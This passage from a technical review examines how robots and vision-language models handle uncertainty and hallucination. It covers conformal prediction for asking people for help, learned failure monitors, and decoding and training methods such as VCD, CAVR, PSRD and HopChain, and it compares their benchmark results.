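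The guarantee holds on average over many situations. If the shelf is dark and the model wrongly gives "reach left" a probability of 0.97, only that option remains, and the robot fetches the bowl without asking. Conformal prediction keeps the total rate of misses, including confident errors like this one, within the permitted 10%, but it doesn't detect those errors.

A 90% guarantee for each step also provides little assurance over a long task. If the errors were independent, the set would contain the right option at every step of a ten-step task only 35% of the time. If each error fell in a different run, every ten-step run could contain one.

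Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each earlier task by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step, and use the resulting threshold at every step of a new task. The right option then stays in the set at every step in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of tasks. The earlier tasks contain only situations that follow correct actions, which is enough because a new task also stays on the correct path as long as the set contains the right option and the person chooses it.

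With 400 earlier tasks, the researchers can be 99% sure that their calibration gives the chosen completion rate. They report that their robots needed 10 to 24% less help than with other methods. But the guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, the robot carries out each step properly, and new tasks resemble the earlier ones. The language model reads a text description of the scene, which comes from an object detector or a source that is always right. If the descriptions were perfect during calibration but later come from a detector that confuses mugs and bowls, the guarantee no longer applies.

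The basic method also assumes that only one option is right. If the shelf held two white mugs and either would do, the robot would have no reason to ask which to fetch. *Introspective Planning* (2024) extends the method to several valid plans, but finds that the resulting sets are usually too cautious.

### Guarantees over a whole route

Feliren and colleagues applied the same idea to navigation, where routes vary in length and the available actions change at every step. Their agents follow written directions through photographed buildings. They first tried the standard method of treating every step of every route as a separate calibration example. They then compared it with ENCP, which gives each route one score, taken from its worst step:

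$$\tilde s = \max_t \frac{1-p(a_t^*)}{2-p_{\max,t}}$$

Here $p(a_t^*)$ is the probability the model gave to the right action at step $t$, and $p_{\max,t}$ is the highest probability it gave to any action. The denominator makes the set larger when no action has a high probability. The table shows results for DUET, one of four navigation models, in buildings that weren't used for calibration.

| Target (%) | Steps covered, standard (%) | Average options | Steps covered, ENCP (%) | Average options |
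|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85.4 | 2.6 | 96.5 | 6.7 |
| 80 | 72.9 | 1.4 | 93.6 | 6.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 89.7 | 5.2 |

The standard method missed every target. ENCP met them, but left the robot with five to seven options on average, which is a lot to ask a person about.

ENCP's formal guarantee is stronger than the step averages in the table. Under it, the set contains the right action at every step of at least the chosen share of routes, provided that new routes resemble the calibration routes. When the researchers split one collection of routes at random, the results matched the target almost exactly. In new buildings, only one of the six tested combinations of model and dataset reached the target for whole routes. A household robot moved to a new home would also be working in a building not used for calibration.

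In a simulation with a helper who always knew the right action, DUET's success rate rose from 71.2% without help to 91.1% with an ask rate of 32.3%. Asking whenever more than one option remained raised the success rate to 98.8% and the ask rate to 68.7%. The guarantee doesn't cover these assisted runs, because help changes where the robot goes and what it sees next.

### Monitoring a robot while it moves

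Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements instead of choosing from a list of options. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that reads such a model's internal vectors during a task and gives each moment a failure score. The network learns from recordings labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, and pushes scores within a failed run to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

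The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over time. Park and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs. If new successful runs resemble the old ones, at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of them will trigger a false alarm at any point. The method does not guarantee how many failures the monitor catches.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. On tasks the monitor hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.834 and 0.892 with two robot models on one simulated benchmark, and 0.713 with a third model on another. If one in five successful runs set off an alarm, a score of 0.713 would mean the monitor caught about 63% of failures. On a real robot arm, it scored 0.914 and 0.972 on two sets of unseen tasks. Token entropy, which Park and colleagues could test on only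 one of the models, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

They also had Qwen3-VL-8B watch the video and judge at every step whether the robot had failed. It scored 0.712, compared with 0.843 for the trained monitor. The scoring rule put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage, because a single frame judged as a failure marked the whole run as failed. If each of 200 frames had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of successful runs would trigger at least one.

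It is unclear whether the trained monitor would catch the robot with the bowl. Park and colleagues' examples are mostly errors in execution, such as a poor grasp or a carrot that misses its bowl. A robot that smoothly carries the wrong object to the coffee machine may produce internal signals much like those of a successful run, especially if the training recordings include no such mistakes. Comparing the object in the gripper with the owner's request would be a more direct way to catch the error. Qwen3-VL took 2.3 seconds per judgement, which is too slow for steering an arm but fast enough for one check before the robot pours the coffee. That check would still fail if the second model also mistook the bowl for a mug.

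## Methods for reducing hallucination and how well they work

A developer can reduce errors such as the household robot calling a bowl a mug by changing how the model selects words, showing it the shelf again, checking each sentence before later steps use it, or training the model differently. Researchers designed most of these methods for single questions about single pictures, so they may not work once the context contains a false statement.

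### Subtracting what the model expects

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, tries to separate what a model sees from what it expects. The software makes a copy $v'$ of the picture $v$, covers it with random noise and runs the model on both. It then subtracts the second set of word scores from the first:

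$$z'_w = (1+\alpha)\,z_w(v,x) - \alpha\,z_w(v',x)$$

Visual contrastive decoding takes the model's word scores for the original image and subtracts its scores for a noisy copy. The noise hides the objects, so the model relies more on what is common in its training data. With a photograph of a black banana, for example, more noise made "black" less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely. Noise also made models more likely to invent objects that are common in the MSCOCO image dataset. HalTrapper uses the same subtraction, but with a list of suspect objects instead of a noisy image.

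Suppose a bowl is at the left end of the shelf and the robot's model is naming it. The scores below are invented, but $\alpha = 1$ is the value Leng and colleagues used.

| Word | Clear picture | Noisy picture | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| bowl | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| spanner | −2.0 | −9.0 | 5.0 |

On the clear picture, "mug" scores slightly higher than "bowl". Adding noise lowers the score of "bowl" by 1.2 but barely affects "mug", which the model expects on a kitchen shelf anyway. Subtracting the noisy-picture scores therefore puts "bowl" ahead of "mug", but it puts "spanner" even further ahead. To prevent this, VCD discards every word whose probability on the clear picture is less than a tenth of the top word's. This removes "spanner", which has only 0.7% of the probability of "mug".

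The cut-off also stops VCD from correcting confident errors. In the earlier example of a darker picture, the model gave "mug" a probability of 0.97 and "bowl", the correct answer, 0.02. The cut-off would discard "bowl" before the subtraction could raise its probability.

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on three 2023 models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, and report gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE. The method needs no training, but it has to run the model twice for each word.

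Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give reasons in *CONCOR* to doubt that the subtraction produces all of this gain. In four contrastive methods, switching on the cut-off while keeping the subtraction the same consistently reduced false objects in captions and raised F1 on POPE. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with ordinary sampling from the whole vocabulary, so part of its lead may come from never choosing very unlikely words.

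Another part of the measured gain can come from a tendency to answer yes. In a test by Chen, Li and colleagues, a model using VCD correctly confirmed 76.6% of present objects, up from 74.4% without it, but also wrongly confirmed 10.4% of absent objects, up from 8.1%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 83.12% to 83.14%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already argued that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination. That claim is too broad, since AvisC, which alters the visual tokens instead of adding noise to the picture as VCD does, improved on both kinds of question and reached 84.5% accuracy.

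Subtraction also affects words that don't name objects. All five contrastive methods that Chen, Li and colleagues examined made captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they had a model continue either a plain opening or one with more adjectives but no additional objects. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations with a false object from 20.0% to 31.7%. A contrastive method could therefore remove one false object while adding descriptive detail that leads to another.

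OPERA (Qidong Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a decoding method that compares several partial answers as the model writes them. It penalises those whose new words rely too heavily on one earlier text token that seems to summarise what came before. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back and picks another word.

The benefit of VCD and OPERA depends on the benchmark. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on several benchmarks. On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, VCD lowered the hallucination rate from 76% to 64%, and OPERA lowered it to 54%. On Object HalBench, OPERA lowered the share of descriptions containing a false object from 46.3% to 45.1%, while VCD raised it to 48.8%.

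### Reinserting the image when entropy rises

MemVR, a 2025 method by Xin Zou and colleagues, feeds visual tokens into the middle of the network a second time when the model seems uncertain. Jiang and colleagues, who built the six-turn MM-Snowball dialogues, use a similar step in their own method, Conflict-Aware Visual Rectification (CAVR). At a layer $\ell$, the software converts the hidden state into probabilities over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ and computes their entropy as a share of the maximum:

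$$U_\ell = \frac{-\sum_{w} p_\ell(w)\ln p_\ell(w)}{\ln|\mathcal V|}$$

If $U_\ell$ exceeds a threshold, the software compares the hidden state $s$ with every visual token $v_j$ and mixes the best matches into the output $F(s)$ of that layer's feed-forward network, which normally supplies information stored in the model's weights:

$$\tilde F(s) = (1-\lambda)\,F(s) + \lambda \sum_j \phi(\langle s, v_j\rangle)\,v_j$$

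Here $\langle s, v_j\rangle$ measures similarity, $\phi$ turns the similarities into weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the image to add. The visual tokens are the ones the encoder made at the start, so this step doesn't re-examine the shelf. The weights are also larger for tokens that resemble the current hidden state. If that state already represents a mug, the software will probably retrieve whatever in the picture looks most like a mug.

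CAVR's second step deals with the dialogue history. The software predicts the next word from the image, history and question together, from the image and question without the history, and from the question alone. The difference between the last two predictions shows how much the image matters for this word. CAVR measures it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and uses it to set the weight of the prediction without history:

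$$\alpha = \min(\beta\cdot \text{JSD},\,1), \qquad z'_w = (1-\alpha)\,z_w(v,h,x) + \alpha\,z_w(v,x)$$

This extends the mixing method that Zhong and colleagues developed for two-turn dialogues. Suppose the history mentions a kettle that isn't in the image. "Kettle" scores 4 and "bowl" scores 2 with the history, but they score 1 and 3 without it. If the scores without the history get a weight of $\alpha = 0.6$, the mixed scores are 2.2 for "kettle" and 2.6 for "bowl", so the model outputs "bowl".

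The calculation can detect that the image changed the prediction, but not whether the model read the image correctly. If the model mistakes the bowl for a mug both with and without the history, a large $\alpha$ only reinforces the mistake. CAVR also needs up to three predictions for every word, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how much time this takes.

### Zooming in

Cropping gives the model new visual tokens instead of reusing the old ones. In LLaVA-1.5's 24-by-24 grid of patches, a mug two patches wide and two high gets four visual tokens. If the software crops the picture to a region around the mug, a quarter of the original width and height, and enlarges it to full size, the mug gets 64. This helps if the camera recorded more detail than the encoder kept from the full picture.

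*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* uses uncertainty to decide when and where to crop an image. After the model answers, the software combines four signs of uncertainty into one score: token entropy, widely spread attention, disagreement between sampled answers, and hedging words such as "possibly". If the score for a claim exceeds 0.3, the software finds parts of the image that got little attention, enlarges them and asks a narrow question about each crop, such as whether it shows a fork. Fixed rules then remove a contradicted claim, add a new detail or insert a hedge. The process repeats up to three times.

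In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a probability of 0.85 that there was a fork on a crowded table, although there was none. The probability fell to 0.42 after the software showed the model an enlarged crop of the middle of the table, and to 0.12 after a second round.

The method's results all come from the same small model, whose accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 75.9% to 80.6%. Accuracy was 78.1% without enlarged crops and 77.2% when the method re-examined random claims, so both enlarging the crops and choosing which claims to check seem to matter. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a difference of nine or ten questions. Performance improved by 12.2 points on attributes but only 5.4 on relations, perhaps because a close-up of one object can leave out what is next to it. With two rounds of checking, an answer took about 8 seconds instead of 3.

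The robot's error would be hard for this method to correct. If the model's attention was on the bowl when it wrote "white mug", the software would check other parts of the shelf. A crop of the right end would show the real mug, but the rules might add a second mug to the answer instead of removing the first.

Some reasoning models can zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. The model outputs the coordinates of a region, and software crops that region and adds the resulting visual tokens to the context before the model continues. OpenAI's o3 (2025) and the small open model PixelReasoner-7B can both do this. PixelReasoner-7B still invented objects when Ma and colleagues tested it, though that alone doesn't show how much cropping helps. Where a model zooms in also depends on its earlier output, so a robot whose model has placed the mug on the left will naturally enlarge the left side of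 the image.

### Catching a false step before the next one uses it

A check after every sentence addresses snowballing more directly, because it can remove a false statement before the model builds on it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues apply such a check to each phrase of a description. They found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors peak at the start of a phrase, where the model introduces something new.

PSRD uses a small reward model to score how well a phrase fits the picture. To produce the training data, LLaVA describes clear and noisy pictures, sometimes with a prompt that encourages speculation, and then judges each of its own phrases against the clear picture. The reward model is CLIP, an image-matching model, which is trained on these judgements to score supported phrases above unsupported ones.

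While LLaVA writes a new description, the reward model scores each phrase. If a phrase scores too low, the software tries starting it with each of the five most probable first words and keeps the version with the highest score. If that version also scores too low, the software rewrites it with a contrastive subtraction like VCD's.

PSRD lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 46.3% to 10.1%, far more than VCD or OPERA did. At its strictest setting, PSRD took four times as long as M3ID, another decoding method.

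Zhang, Sun and colleagues also report that PSRD stops errors from spreading, because the hallucination rate rose by an average of only 0.07 percentage points per phrase, compared with 0.35 for plain LLaVA. But this average depends only on the first and last rates, since those in between cancel out. A rising rate also doesn't show that one error caused the next. Zheng and colleagues attribute a similar rise to models running out of real objects to describe.

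*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to reasoning chains. A detector finds the first step that describes the picture incorrectly. The model rewrites that step, with up to three attempts, and then continues from the corrected text so that later steps don't build on the error.

They tested this with the reasoning model ThinkLite-VL-7B on the visual-detail benchmark MMVP. The table compares three detectors.

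| Detector | Steps about the picture that are false (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

A strong outside model removed most of the false steps, while ThinkLite-VL found few of its own. Removing false steps didn't reliably improve the answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the chains became much more faithful, but accuracy fell by three points. The size of the improvement in faithfulness is uncertain because Claude 4 Sonnet judged which steps were false. It may miss the same errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.69 with human ratings.

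Cost is one reason to use a small vision-language model on the robot even when the developer has access to a stronger one. The small model can write every step, and the large one only has to read them.

### Training against provoked hallucinations

Preference training uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the better one. *Seeing Through the Chain* applies it to reasoning chains with a method called C3PO. The first stage shortens the model's own chains by dropping the least informative 10% of tokens, then trains the model to reason in this shortened style.

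For the second stage, a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, corrects false statements in the chains. Each corrected chain $c^+$ is the preferred example. The rejected example $c^-$ is the original chain or one of two chains that the researchers deliberately made worse. For one of these, they masked 30% of the picture. For the other, they told the model to rely on its expectations and partly ignore the image. Training then minimises a loss of the form

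$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(c^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(c^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c^-)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good chain becomes more probable relative to the bad one, so it would fall even if training halved the good chain's probability and cut the bad chain's to a tenth. C3PO therefore adds a term that penalises any drop in the probability of the good chain.

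The method used 20,000 image-question pairs and five reasoning models of about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the percentage of captions for 300 pictures with at least one object that isn't in the picture. RLAIF-V is an older preference-training method for models that don't write reasoning chains.

| Model | Before | RLAIF-V | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
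| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 35.0 |
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 39.0 | 35.0 |

C3PO helped every model, but for R1-Onevision the gain was about five captions. For Orsta-R1, training without the deliberately worsened chains gave 37.0% instead of 35.3%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the training. RLAIF-V made two of the models worse, although Zhang, Sun and colleagues list it as having lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 10.5%. A method that works very well on a captioning model may therefore do little for one that reasons before it answers.

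Training needs computing power and a source of corrected examples, but it does not slow the model down afterward. V-STAR, which Qian and colleagues trained to reward visual attention at uncertain transitions, also runs no slower after training.

### Questions that need every step

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer, and a model can often reach that answer despite a false step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HopChain*, wrote training questions that make this difficult. One of them asks about a photograph of toys:

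1. Count the visible eyes of the black sheep. There are 2.
2. Check the paper behind it for readable text. There is none, so the reference value is 10.
3. Count the eyes on the first doll to the right. It has none.
4. Find a second doll and count the letters of the title word on the paper in front of it. There are 7.
5. Add the eyes, multiply by the letters and add the reference value: $(2+0)\times 7+10 = 24$.
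6. Multiply by the number of toy figures: $24 \times 3 = 72$.

If the model hallucinates a single eye on the first doll, it computes $(2+1)\times 7+10 = 31$, gives a final answer of 93, and receives no reward.

To produce such questions in bulk, the researchers had a large Qwen model list the kinds of objects in a picture, used the segmentation program SAM3 to locate each one, and had the Qwen model write a linked question about three to six of them. Four people solved every question separately. The researchers kept a question only if all four agreed and a weaker model sometimes failed it. This left 6,000 to 8,000 questions for each of the two models they trained, Qwen3.5 versions with 35 and 397 billion parameters.

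Adding the questions to the usual training data improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for both models. The larger model's score rose from 28.6 to 32.2 on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, and from 74.6 to 77.2 on CharXiv, a chart-reading test. Scores barely changed on HallusionBench, which tests specifically for hallucination and visual illusions, going from 66.64 to 66.50 for the smaller model and from 67.48 to 67.86 for the larger.

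The method may still reduce hallucination. Annotators sorted a sample of the wrong answers that the larger model gave before it was trained on the new questions. According to The Decoder's news report on HopChain, 64.9% were errors of perception and 27.8% were errors of logic. The perception errors included wrong counts of the dots on ladybirds, which are statements that the image doesn't support. The errors that training corrected had a similar mix.

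To test whether the long chains matter, Wang, Liu and colleagues shortened the training questions. Without any of the new questions, the smaller model averaged 68.5 across five benchmarks. Training with the full questions raised the average to 70.4, but using only the second half of each question lowered it to 66.7, and using only the last step lowered it to 64.3. The original training data consisted of mathematics questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the roughly two-point gain came from linking the steps and how much from training on difficult images.

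HopChain is the only method in this section with results from a model of nearly 400 billion parameters. Most of the others have results only from models of about 7 billion.

### Seven methods in a polluted dialogue

Jiang and colleagues tested CAVR and six other methods on the MM-Snowball dialogues, in which the user's questions assume something false from Turn 3 onwards. Zhong and colleagues proposed RVD. DoLA and DeCo adjust the final prediction using predictions from earlier layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

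| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.30 | 32.75 | 3.15 | 46.90 | 0.50 |
| VCD | 51.20 | 32.70 | 2.75 | 47.00 | 0.50 |
| OPERA | 51.25 | 32.95 | 2.90 | 46.95 | 0.55 |
| DoLA | 51.65 | 32.45 | 2.85 | 47.25 | 0.40 |
| DeCo | 52.30 | 33.00 | 3.10 | 47.50 | 0.60 |
| MemVR | 51.65 | 32.70 | 3.20 | 47.65 | 0.50 |
| RVD | 51.80 | 32.80 | 3.30 | 47.20 | 0.50 |
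| CAVR | 51.65 | 33.05 | 3.50 | 47.85 | 0.65 |

CAVR did best at Turn 5, where it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 3.15% to 3.50%, or from 63 to 70 correct answers in a test of 2,000 dialogues. This result does not support Jiang and colleagues' claim that CAVR "effectively re-anchors the model to the visual evidence", because the model was still wrong in 96.5% of dialogues. Four of the other methods slightly lowered its accuracy compared with using no method.

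RVD may fail on MM-Snowball because the questions often repeat the error in the history. In the two-turn test by Zhong and colleagues, where RVD more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description, the question was neutral, so a prediction made without the history avoided the error. Removing the history from an MM-Snowball question such as "Since it is steaming, will the coffee be ready soon?" leaves the claim that something is steaming and removes the context needed to interpret "it". RVD and the second step of CAVR then compare two predictions that both rest on the false premise.

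Telling the model to look closely at the image again helped far more than any of the seven methods. When the user did this at Turn 6, unmodified Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly 46.90% of the time. An easier question and the hint of an error probably account for part of that jump, but the model evidently still had visual information that the decoding methods failed to make it use.

The choice of model also mattered more than the added method. With no method added, GPT-5, Seed-1.6 and Kimi K2.5 answered between 49 and 65% of the Turn 5 questions correctly. The comparison of methods covers only the two small models, so it doesn't show whether CAVR would help a model that is already resistant. It also leaves out methods that check individual steps or retrain the model. Those might do better, but a detector that compares each sentence with the picture would have to reject what the user says as well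 as what the model writes.

### Lost detail and over-refusal

A model can avoid false statements by describing less. The AMBER benchmark measures this by counting how many of a picture's objects the description covers. The table shows figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B from Zhang, Sun and colleagues, with GPT-4V for comparison. HSA-DPO is another preference method.

| Method | Mentioned objects that are false (%) | Real objects covered (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
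|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| VCD | 6.7 | 46.5 | 27.8 |
| PSRD | 3.9 | 48.2 | 20.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 2.9 | 50.2 | 16.0 |
| HSA-DPO | 2.1 | 47.3 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4V, no method | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 |

Every method in the table reduced coverage. VCD lost the most detail and improved the least, while RLAIF-V lost very little. GPT-4V covered far more of each picture, which partly explains why so many of its descriptions contained at least one error.

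The loss of coverage can be larger on other models. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, PSRD reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 37.6% to 21.1%, but coverage fell from 55.8% to 45.3%. The share of mentioned objects that were false also fell, from 7.1% to 4.7%, so the improvement did not come only from saying less. Leaving a bowl out of a caption may not matter, but a robot choosing between a mug and a bowl needs both in its description.

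On yes-or-no questions, a method can also cause over-refusal, in which the model denies the presence of objects that are in the image. ICD, a contrastive method that disturbs the instruction instead of the image, reduced false confirmations from 8.1% to 7.0% in the test by Chen, Li and colleagues. But the share of present objects that the model confirmed also fell, from 74.4% to 72.9%, and overall accuracy was slightly lower.

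The re-examination method seems to have a stronger effect of this kind. On POPE's adversarial questions, where the correct answer is "yes" half the time, the model's share of "yes" answers fell from 68.2% to 56.4%. Together with the accuracies, this implies that the model wrongly confirmed about 26% of absent objects, down from 42%, and correctly confirmed about 87% of present ones, down from 94%. These are rough estimates, because the F1 scores in the paper don't quite fit its other figures. The change improves accuracy on the benchmark, but it may be a poor trade for a robot that needs to find a mug, since the model would more often miss one that is on the shelf.

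Extra computation adds up over a long task. If re-examination adds five seconds per answer, an agent that uses it at each of 50 steps takes over four minutes longer. Re-examining only when the model is uncertain saves most of that time, but it misses hallucinations the model is confident about.

### Confident errors and entropy triggers

MemVR, CAVR and the re-examination method all act on signs of uncertainty. CAVR's scale divides entropy by its maximum, which is 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. When the model wavered between "mug", "cup" and "bowl", the entropy was 1.01 nats, or 0.10 on this scale. For the darker picture, where the model was almost sure of the wrong word, it was 0.15 nats, or 0.014. A threshold between the two values would make the software check the image again in the first case, where much of the doubt is about wording, but not in the second, where the model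 is confidently wrong.

CAVR has a slight advantage here because it can measure entropy in the middle layers, which may still be high when entropy in the final output is low. The re-examination method also uses other warning signs. But the errors that Ta and colleagues studied, such as the bag that Qwen2.5-VL called a "pouch" every time, produce little disagreement between samples and no hedging. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also mean checking many correct answers.

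If 40% of a model's errors are confident, a second look triggered only by uncertainty will miss them, and at least that 40% will remain however good it is. Checks at fixed points avoid this limit. UQ-DAAAM's first three views of each object are fixed in this way, but its requests for more views depend on uncertainty. A robot could also ask its owner before any action that is hard to undo, however confident it is.

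Another option is to use an outside detector. Uppaal and colleagues compared several ways to find false steps in ThinkLite-VL's reasoning chains, scoring each by F1 on the false steps, where 100 is perfect. Three detectors that used the model's internal states scored between 9 and 25, and asking the model itself scored 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98, but the reference labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, so that score mainly measures how often two related models agree. If both misread a picture in the same way, the false step would count as correct.
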